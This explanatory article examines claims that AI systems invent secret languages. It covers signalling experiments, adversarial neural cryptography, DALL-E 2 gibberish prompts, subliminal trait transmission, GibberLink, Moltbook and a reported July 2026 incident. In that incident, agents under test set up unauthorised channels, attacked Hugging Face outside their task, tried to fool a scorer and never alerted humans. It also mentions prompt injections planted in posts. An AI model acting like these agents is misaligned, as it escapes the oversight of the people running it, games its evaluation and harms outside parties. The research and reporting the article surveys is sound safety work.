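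After training, the agents used separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and, in larger groups, individual agents. The researchers print one agent's messages as "GOTO, GREEN", but they added the English labels for readers. The agents usually sent the symbol for going first, because the listener could start moving before it received the destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

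This structure depended partly on choices the researchers made. They penalised large vocabularies, which discouraged synonyms, and gave an extra reward for correctly predicting other agents' goals. When the researchers turned the symbols off and let the agents see each other, the agents pointed by turning their gaze towards a landmark. If they couldn't see each other's gaze, one agent led the other to the landmark. If an agent's partner could see nothing, the agent pushed its partner there.

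Batra, who co-wrote the Facebook paper, also worked on *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), which questioned how easily such languages appear. The experiment used 64 imaginary objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One bot saw an object. The other was told which two of the object's attributes to find out, such as colour and shape, and had two rounds of questions and answers to do it. The researchers trained the bots on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

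With 64 symbols each, the bots solved every training example but named both attributes correctly for only 25.6% of the new objects. The answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a red, filled triangle. The bots therefore had no agreed pair of symbols for a new combination of attributes.

The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and four for answers, and removed the answering bot's memory between rounds. Each symbol now had to mean the same thing in both rounds, because the bot had no record of which round it was in. Y came to mean "shape?" and X "colour?", and 2 in reply to Y meant "square". Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%.

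Later work encouraged this structure in other ways. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) used successive generations of agents, each of which learned from a limited sample of the previous generation's messages and had to infer the rest. This favours codes with regular parts. Even so, *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) notes that agents settle more easily on an unsystematic code than on a fully compositional one. "Invented a language" is therefore most accurate for agents whose designers restricted them until their code became systematic, such as the bots, whose language had seven symbols.

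### Networks that learned to encrypt

An earlier experiment at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had secrecy as its explicit goal, whereas these games did not reward agents for hiding their messages from anyone. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three neural networks called Alice, Bob and Eve, the traditional names in cryptography for two correspondents and an eavesdropper. Alice received a random message of 16 bits (ones and zeros) and a random 16-bit key, and produced a scrambled version of the message. Bob and Eve both had to reconstruct the message from the scrambled version, but only Bob was also given the key.

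The researchers did not supply an encryption method. They trained Eve to get as few bits wrong as possible, and Alice and Bob to make the following penalty as small as possible:

penalty = Bob's error + (8 − Eve's error)² / 64

Both errors are in bits. Random guessing gets about 8 of the 16 bits wrong, so the second term is 0 when Eve does no better than chance and 1 when it gets every bit right. The formula doesn't reward Alice and Bob for making Eve wrong about every bit, because Eve could then flip every answer and get them all right.

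Six of the 20 training runs failed. For each of the other 14, Abadi and Andersen stopped training Alice and Bob and trained a new Eve from scratch five times. The new Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, averaging 6.1. They counted a run as successful if Bob got at most 0.05 bits wrong on average and Eve got at least 6 wrong, and ten of the 20 runs met this standard. Even in the successful runs, Eve did better than chance, which would be a serious flaw in a conventional cipher. In a version with public keys, most runs failed to keep the messages secret from Eve.

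A futurist's blog post, 311 Institute's *Yet another AI has invented its own secret gibberish language to communicate*, mentions the experiment alongside the Facebook bots as a case in which a Google AI "encrypted its communications". That is true, but the post omits that people had set encryption as the task. The eavesdropper was a third network, and the researchers had the keys and could run Bob on any message they wanted to read.

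The researchers only partly worked out how the cipher itself operated. In one run they examined, changing one bit of the key substantially changed three to six of the 16 numbers in the scrambled message, so the networks had not simply combined each message bit with one key bit.

### The "interlingua" in Google's translator

A month later, another Google team reported a result that sounded even more like a machine language. Google supported more than 100 languages at the time, and translating each pair in each direction with a separate model would in theory have required about 10,000 models. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several language pairs at once, with a marker at the start of each sentence to indicate the target language.

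The network could then translate between languages that were never paired in its training data. The researchers tested this with Portuguese and Spanish using BLEU, a standard score that is higher the more closely a translation matches human ones.

| Method of translating Portuguese into Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One network trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
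| One network trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| Translation into English first, then into Spanish | 30.91 |
| A network trained directly on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.50 |

Translating directly between two languages the system had not been trained to pair worked, but less well than translating through English. For Spanish to Japanese, a much less similar pair, direct translation scored 9.14, compared with 18.00 through English.

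To explain how it could work, Johnson and colleagues looked for an interlingua, an old term in machine translation for a representation of meaning shared by all the languages. They took 74 sentences, each with English, Japanese and Korean versions, had a network translate each version into the other two languages, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. When they plotted these numbers as points in space, sentences with the same meaning clustered together, whatever the language.

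In a second network, many of the Portuguese to Spanish translations formed a cluster of their own, away from the language pairs the network had been trained on, and these tended to be worse. The further such a translation lay from an ordinary one of the same sentence, the lower its score tended to be (correlation −0.42). The shared representation was therefore only partial, and the researchers wrote that their analysis "hints at" an interlingua.

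The interlingua in Google's translator consisted of numbers inside one network, which did not send them to anyone. Calling it an internal language might make people picture a message they could not read. Engineers later built a shared representation of this kind on purpose. In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018), it allowed a program trained on English Yelp reviews to classify French and German ones too.

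### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

In 2022 the claim of a machine language came from the researchers themselves. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated images from written descriptions, but the text in its images was usually gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, fed some of this gibberish back to the model as a description.

They began by asking the model for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. When they entered a word from the resulting picture, "Vicootes", the model drew vegetables. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", from the same picture, produced birds. The researchers suggested that the farmers were discussing birds interfering with their vegetables. A longer phrase produced bugs or pests about half the time and mostly other animals the rest of the time. When they joined this phrase to the bird phrase with the word "eating",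 some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that their method didn't always work and that reliable phrases were hard to find. They had found theirs by picking out pieces of text and trying various prompts, and they gave no count of the failures. They suspected that the phrases were adversarial examples, inputs that cause a model to respond in a way its designers did not intend. On this account, the part of the system that turns text into numbers happened to place the nonsense phrase close to "bird".

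The paper described a "vocabulary", but headlines called it a "secret language". Felton (2022), in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, did report other researchers' objections. The full headline of HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* also mentioned Skynet. Analytics India Magazine called the finding an "eerie throwback" to 2017 and repeated the false story that Facebook "was forced to shut down" an AI system that had started to use a secret language.

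Critics replied within days. The analyst Benjamin Hilton, whom Felton quotes, asked for two whales talking about food and got "Evve waeles", which he took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Daras's whale prompt had produced a string that led to pictures of food, but Hilton thought this was luck. He also found that adding words such as "3D render" changed what some of the phrases produced. But the bird phrase gave him birds every time, and he concluded, "so there's for sure something to this".

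Bach (2022) accepted that a nonsense phrase could lead to pictures of birds, but denied that the gibberish in the model's pictures expressed such meanings, because the model produced different "secret words" every time. The headlines had merged these two claims. Hilton's results similarly suggest that some strings affect the model consistently, but there is little evidence that the farmers' subtitles meant anything. To test whether the gibberish in pictures has meaning, researchers would have to feed every string from a large set of pictures back into the model and count how many matched the scene, without first picking out the promising ones.

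It is still unclear why the bird phrase worked. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* noted that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of a family of birds. DALL-E 2 split words into fragments before processing them, so a made-up word could share fragments with a real one. According to the article, this explanation was incomplete because removing single characters from the phrases changed the images in very specific ways. Outside researchers could not inspect the model's internal workings at the time.

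In a reply quoted by HotHardware, Daras told critics that an adversarial attack "does not need to work all the time". He was right that even an unreliable phrase could be a security problem, whether or not the model has a secret language, since someone might use the phrase to get a forbidden request past a filter that looks for ordinary words.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A discovery from 2025 is harder to explain away. Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output appears to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

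1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about topics related to the trait, such as its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a student model sometimes expresses enthusiasm for cats after training on data generated by a teacher model that favors them, even when that data consists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982" and never mentions an animal. The effect appears most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same original model.

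*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction, such as towards cats. The researchers added a cat vector to a teacher model, used it to generate number sequences, and trained student models on them. The students then chose cats about 20 times as often as an unmodified model did. When the researchers removed the cat direction from the teacher while generating the data, the students did not acquire the preference. On this account, a preference for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student with the same internal layout can most easily reproduce those numbers by shifting in the same direction.

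*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) replicated the main result but found that the strength of the effect depended on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, showed no effect. Restricting the numbers that the teacher could choose from made the effect stronger, although fewer choices might seem to leave less room for a trace of the trait.

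The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a way of adapting a model with less computation by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. According to the paper, OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the service Cloud and colleagues used to adapt GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't easily check how far LoRA explains those results.

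In these experiments, the student changed only because people trained it on the teacher's output. The teacher had no aim of influencing anyone, though the word "subliminal" could suggest that one AI was secretly messaging another. Researchers study deliberately hidden messages between models as a separate problem. The effect can be harmful even without intent, because a developer who removes every suspicious word from the training data could still pass on an unwanted trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier studies have also transmitted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

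### GibberLink

GibberLink, the most widely viewed of these cases, was a deliberate demonstration rather than a discovery. Two software engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built it in February 2025 at a London hackathon held by ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. In their video, a caller's AI assistant phones a hotel about a booking and reaches another AI assistant. After the two identify each other as AI, they switch from English to electronic sounds. Tom's Guide's *What is 'Gibberlink'?* reported that the video had more than 13.7 million views.

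The engineers had programmed the switch. According to a forum post, *Gibberlink*, each assistant had access to a software function and was instructed to call it when the other speaker was an AI agent that had agreed to change modes. Otherwise, the assistants were to continue in English. The sounds came from ggwave, an open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that encodes short pieces of data as audio, much as old modems did.

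The clip displayed the English text on screen while the assistants beeped, as Sportskeeda's *What is Gibberlink Mode?* noted. Anyone can also decode the conversation by playing the video to ggwave's free web demonstration.

Several headlines still presented the clip as unsettling. TechRadar's *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language* called this "the last thing we need". HotHardware's *Watch Two AIs Freakishly Talk In Their Own Language* added "When Humans Aren't Around", but the article explained that the assistants had not invented a code to plot a takeover. Tom's Guide credited the two engineers but wrote of "machines developing their own languages" and a step towards AI autonomy. It also said that GibberLink kept the data confidential, which is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that anyone can decode.

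ElevenLabs contributed to this impression. Its showcase page, *Gibberlink*, calls the project "AI's secret language", although it also names the engineers and the software. In *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the company imagines customer service bots that talk to each other in their own mode and then send a short report to the person in charge. This raises a reasonable question about oversight, because that person would depend on the report unless somebody also kept and decoded the recording.

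### Which cases left an open question

Only some of these cases fit the four technical events that the phrase "secret language" has described.

| Case | Type of event | Whether people could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the 2017 signalling experiments | Emergent communication | Yes, by comparing the symbols with what the agents saw and did, though a large codebook has to be worked out entry by entry |
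| Alice and Bob | Emergent communication, with secrecy as a goal that people set | The messages, yes; the encryption method, only in part |
| Google's interlingua | None of the four: the internal state of one network | Only indirectly, by mapping which sentences lay close together |
| DALL-E 2's vocabulary | None of the four: one model's reaction to unusual input | A few phrases, by trial and error |
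| Subliminal learning | None of the four: a side effect of training one model on another's output | Not by reading the data |
| GibberLink | A designed protocol | Yes, with free software |

None of these experiments and demonstrations involved unsanctioned coordination or role-played text. Role-played text became central a year later, when agents on Moltbook posted about wanting private channels.

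Subliminal learning left the most serious open question about people's ability to read what passes between machines. Someone who had the signalling agents' messages and knew the situation could recover their meaning, but an inspector can have every number in the subliminal learning data, understand the task completely and still miss the trait. Researchers have begun to find other ways to detect such traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from the changes that training makes inside the student model, and cites work that recovers them from the training data by searching for a prompt that would explain it. Both approaches need access that the public and most journalists don't have, and neither has yet been shown to catch a trait nobody was looking for.

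## Moltbook in early 2026: observing a social network of AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Within a week, screenshots of agents discussing a private language had led to headlines about bots plotting humanity's downfall. Unlike Facebook's chatbots, which had drifted away from English in 2017 without mentioning it, Moltbook's agents wrote about giving up English in fluent English. Anyone checking the story first had to find out whether agents or people had written the posts.

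### How posts got onto Moltbook

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program created by Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to files and messaging apps so that the model can carry out tasks. According to the Associated Press report *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht wanted his agent to do more than answer emails. He and the agent built Moltbook, a site where bots could spend spare time "with their own kind". The site resembled Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities.

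Agents joined because their owners sent them. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe the procedure:

1. The owner installs a file of instructions for using Moltbook.
2. The agent registers with the site, and the owner confirms this by email and with a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes it to work through a list of tasks.
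4. At each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed, and may then comment or post.

The agents checked in about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. An agent could therefore keep posting for weeks without further instructions.

Owners still had a lot of control over what appeared on the site, and readers saw the same kind of post however it was produced. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in detail and others loosely. An owner could also dictate a post, and the Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reported that users were sharing screenshots of themselves doing so. The security company Wiz found that anyone with an agent's access key could bypass the agent and send text straight to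 the site, which had no way to check whether an AI had written it.

### A week of alarm

On Friday 30 January, Moltbook's account on X announced that the site had 2,129 agents and more than 10,000 posts. Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, describes the screenshots that spread next. In one, an agent asked whether agents should create a language only they could understand, to communicate "privately without human oversight". In another, an agent asked why agents used English at all. In a third, an agent argued for private spaces away from people.

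Well-known figures responded before anyone had checked the posts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently ("takeoff" means a rapid rise in what AI can do). He said the agents were even discussing how to speak privately. Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence. Karpathy later called the site a "dumpster fire".

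The New York Post announced that "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". Kahn quotes a technology site's report that an AI was calling on others "to invent a secret language to avoid humans". Kahn also found that other outlets described the discussions as spontaneous and free of human intervention. This claim had the least support, since none of these outlets could tell from a screenshot what an agent's owner had told it to do.

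Some researchers also took the posts at face value. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), a paper released before peer review, discusses an agent's proposal to replace English with a notation built from 256 logical elements. The paper calls this "language encryption" and describes the notation as becoming a local standard within a few rounds of interaction. But agents can praise a proposed language without being able to use it. Good evidence of adoption would be messages in the new notation that other agents acted on correctly.

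### Where the screenshots came from

Harlan Stewart linked two of the three most viral screenshots to people marketing messaging apps and said that the post in the third did not exist. The bot that had proposed a language for agents belonged to a man marketing an app for messages between AIs. In a post on X quoted by 9to5Mac, Stewart warned that a lot of "the Moltbook stuff is fake". He had no obvious reason to play the story down, since he works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

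Brown is more cautious about the third screenshot and writes that the post may never have existed. This wording is safer because a search can miss a deleted post.

The blog Astral Codex Ten described a similar case, in which an agent called Eudaemon campaigned for encrypted messaging that would be safe from "humans watching the feed". The app it preferred turned out to be its owner's product. The blog's author saw this as a story more about "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control, than about rebellion. The account was prominent. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks eudaemon_0 second among Moltbook's agents by how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. The account's profile offers to connect agents securely through a service called ClaudeConnect.

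An owner's interest in selling a product explains why such a post appeared, but not who wrote it. The owner could have typed the text or ordered the agent to write it. An agent that knew about its owner's product might also have recommended the product without being asked. In all of these cases, a person's business interests can explain the demand for secrecy.

Other claims of human authorship are harder to assess. Peter Girnus said on X that he had written the post Karpathy shared, a manifesto, in 20 minutes. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reports this as an allegation. People had a reason to take credit for a famous hoax, so his claim needs checking as much as the original post did.

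### Judging autonomy from the timing of posts

In a preprint dated 12 February, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate from the timing of posts how much of the site people were steering. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in whenever he feels like it should break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

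coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their average. Two invented agents, each with five posts and therefore four gaps, illustrate this.

| Agent | Gaps between posts (hours) | Average gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | Very regular |
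| B | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.3 | Irregular |

Li counted agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days, but 82% of the agents had fewer than the five posts needed for a score. Of the 9,838 agents with scores, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

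Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and compared how common the theme was before and after a shutdown of the site in early February.

| Theme | First poster's timing | Share of posts before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2%, then 4.0% | Probably started by people |
| "Crustafarianism", a joke religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 0.51%, then 0.18% | Probably started by people |
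| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43%, then 0.06% | Probably started by people |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 17.2%, then 4.4% | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 0.75%, then 0.48% | Mixed |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". But the result for secret languages is inconclusive. The first account to post about them had no usable timing record, and the theme declined less than any other. Li's search terms included "AI-to-AI" and "communicate in", which would also have picked up harmless posts. Stewart's tracing is therefore better evidence about the secret-language screenshots than Li's much larger study.

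The measure can also misclassify agents. Agent B might have an owner who asked for several posts in an evening and then went to bed, or it might equally have been running on a laptop that was switched off overnight. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts at a random half of its check-ins will have a coefficient of about 0.7, outside the autonomous range even though nobody has interfered. And if Agent A's owner had ordered it to demand a secret language at every check-in, it would still count as autonomous.

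Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of Moltbook's instructions that the check-in schedule changed on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks Li studied. An agent that posted at every check-in might have ten gaps of four hours before the change and forty gaps of half an hour after it. Its average gap would be 1.2 hours and the standard deviation 1.4, giving a coefficient of variation of about 1.17. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly. Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study, counting comments as well as posts. They classed 99 of them as irregular, but many acted less than a minute apart, which the researchers took as a sign of automation.

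Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin, and relies on the shutdown to validate the method. After the shutdown, every agent needed a new access key. Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but elsewhere in the preprint describes the heartbeat-driven agents as resuming before their owners did. Since owners had to renew the key for both kinds of agent, it isn't obvious which should have been faster. Li also gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the shutdown, and only the later date fits its stated length of 44 hours.

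Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional wording, had almost no statistical association with timing. Li takes this to mean that the measures capture different kinds of influence, but the same result would be expected if irregular timing had little to do with people. In a note, Li says that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. The study gives good reason to doubt that the viral themes arose spontaneously, but its figure of 54.8% is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how many agents people were steering.

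### How many people were behind the agents

*Hacking Moltbook*, a security review by Wiz, reported that the site's database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. This was the most widely repeated figure about human involvement. The review concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because anyone could register accounts in bulk. Gal Nagli, who led the Wiz research, told the Associated Press that he had used his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, the rest average about 29 per owner. Most registered agents also never posted. Li found 55,932 agents active by 10 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 that had posted by 9 March.

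Zerhoudi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They matched agents' profiles to 106,916 accounts on X, found that 99.99% of these accounts had only one agent, and inferred that there were no bot farms. But the typical owner's account had no followers and the default picture, so one person could have run many of them. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (October 2026) found 2.92 million agents registered on the site, of which 214,000 had a verified human owner. None of these counts measures how many people chose what their agents posted.

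### How much the agents interacted

A plot would require agents to respond to one another, and several research teams measured how often they did. One common measure is reciprocity, the share of connections in which both agents have replied to each other.

| Study | Reciprocity | Depth of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 1.1% | 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 3.3% | In 85.6% of discussions, no comment received a reply |
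| *Agents in the Wild* | 4.1% | 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post |

For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22% for Twitter and 30–60% for other online communities. They also found that 91.4% of authors never returned to comment under their own posts, and that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found the same pattern in the first week, when most comments got no reply and the replies that came usually took seconds. Eziz notes that the site's ranking of posts or the scheduling of agents could produce this pattern, so it may be weak evidence of what the models could do elsewhere.

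*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for longer-term effects. The agents hardly adapted to one another, and no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. These findings make it less likely that a new language spread across the site, although a small group could have used one without affecting the averages.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found more similarity to human communities. Across over 4 million posts, attention concentrated on a few popular items and faded over time, much as it does on sites for people. The two sets of results are compatible because a few posts can attract most of the comments without any two agents holding a conversation.

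Accounts on Moltbook did coordinate, but people and the site's own instructions caused the clearest cases. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments posted up to 5 February, and they wrote nearly all of theirs on that day. When several of these accounts commented under the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that a single operator was running a script, although the comments varied enough that there may have been several operators. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) estimates that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign.

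The site's instructions reached far more agents. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what newcomers could do in their first 24 hours, and their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, general advice such as upvoting good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Thousands of agents acted in parallel because they had all downloaded the same file, which anyone could read.

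### Why language models write about secrecy

A language model continues the text it is given. For an agent on Moltbook, that text included its owner's description of its personality, the site's instructions and recent posts by other agents. The instructions suggested starting "a discussion about AI/agent life". The setting also resembled familiar stories in which machines talk among themselves while humans watch, and one of the machines often proposes getting away from the humans. The same model would be more likely to ask about plant diseases than to propose escape if it were posting on a gardening forum.

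Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told the Associated Press that he was not surprised. He said an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with "AI tropes associated with it". Batra told Kahn that the models had also trained on coverage of his 2017 experiment. He was inferring this from how companies train models, but it is plausible, since the articles had been online for more than eight years. Stories that wrongly said bots had invented a secret language may therefore have helped later bots write about inventing one.

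Batra also explained how a theme could spread between agents. Once one bot posts about robot consciousness, the post becomes part of the input of every bot that reads it, which makes more posts on the subject likely. The models don't have to learn anything for this to happen. Some agents may have carried ideas between sessions, though. *When Agents Talk* lists a memory file among the agents' standard components, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no lasting memory.

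Agents also made up events. One user quoted by Brown said his agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place. Since agents can invent events, a post in which an agent says it wants privacy is poor evidence that it does.

The role-play explanation can account for almost anything a model writes, which is a weakness. Behaviour would be more informative than text. An agent that set up a hidden channel without any prompt about secrecy, kept using it across tasks and concealed it when questioned would be much harder to explain as role-play. None of the three viral screenshots showed anything like that. OpenAI's agents did build an unapproved channel in July 2026, but they were working on a task, not responding to an invitation to talk about their lives on a forum.

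Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed in March to buy the site. In the samples of Moltbook posts that Exame analysed, the share using terms related to consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% in the early phase to 1.1% between June and September, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the later posts, so much of the shift may reflect who was still posting.

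### Harm without intent, and the security faults

The best reply to the debunkers is that an agent with tools can do damage whether or not it means what it writes. Suppose an agent reads a post urging others to move to an encrypted app, and continues the story by installing the app and sending its owner's files through it. The harm to the owner is much the same even if the model was only playing a part. A commenter quoted by Brown objected that agents "only have tools we give them", but OpenClaw's users had already given their agents access to files and messaging accounts.

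This reply is correct, but it also means that talk of plotting is a poor guide to the danger, which depends on what an agent can do and whose instructions it follows. A dull post with a hidden command, such as an instruction for any agent reading it to hand over its owner's data, could do more harm than a manifesto. Kahn cites an analysis that found such commands, known as prompt injections, in 2.6% of posts. *When Agents Talk* attributes prompt injection campaigns to people who had got around the site's checks on agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found leaked passwords and keys, and templates for breaking into servers by guessing passwords.

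The site itself was insecure. Schlicht had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" and had left the programming to AI. Within minutes of looking, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally harmless because the database restricts what its holder can do, but nobody had switched those restrictions on. According to Wiz, anyone could read the access keys of all 1.5 million agents and some 35,000 email addresses, and could take over any agent.

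The agents were already exchanging private messages while the public worried that they might start talking where people could not see. Their owners believed outsiders could not read these messages, but the database held 4,060 conversations unencrypted and open to anyone who looked. Some contained working credentials for other services.

Nagli also found that he could change posts on the live site, and proved it by replacing one with a test message. An attacker could have used the same fault to falsify a popular agent's posts or to plant commands for thousands of other agents to read. Wiz reported the first problem to Moltbook late on 31 January, and the site had fixed the last one about three hours later. It may be impossible to tell whether anyone had altered posts before then.

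As early as 2 February, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers considered the security problems more serious than the doubts about who was posting. Four days later, Fortune ran the Associated Press report. Its longest section covers the security faults and human infiltration of the site, but the headline said that agents had started "their own religion" and were plotting "to overthrow humans".

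## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: confirmed coordination and the dispute over how to report it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks set up a private channel, as agents on Moltbook had written about doing, and used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published the results on 26 August. Several headline claims that were false of earlier systems were true of this one. The results also started an argument over whether words like "civilization", "conspiracy" and "rogue" describe what happened.

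### What the investigators found

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests that require an agent to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages in a service they all used, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

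The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, posted a message asking for ideas. It had concluded that the task could not be done in the required way. METR also calls the task impossible, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed, sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received a task derived from one of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments. The agents also adopted rules, such as posting "HOLD" to stop others from touching shared equipment, or inviting a "VETO" before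 a risky step. The rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

As the attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. METR could read the reasoning text of many of them, the running notes that a model produces before it acts. In these notes, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was not part of the task. One agent noted that it was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found one agent that declined to take part, and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and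 six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using any such check, and by METR's account the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that before she became one of the three investigators, she had assumed the attack was an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

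METR used an AI tool to label why 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour appeared to have done so. The tool labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 25 as assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and reasoning text may omit some of what shaped an agent's behaviour. The timing still supports the finding, because the agents could already produce the flags and had no need to steal them.

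### What was secret, and what people could read

OpenAI had come close to discovering the messaging before the attack. METR cites a talk in which the company said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI's staff investigated, paused some tests, dealt with a security hole and replaced the shared service, which erased the messages on it. Two days later, agents were leaving messages on the new service. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) that the staff had fixed the fault without realising that agents were using the service to communicate.

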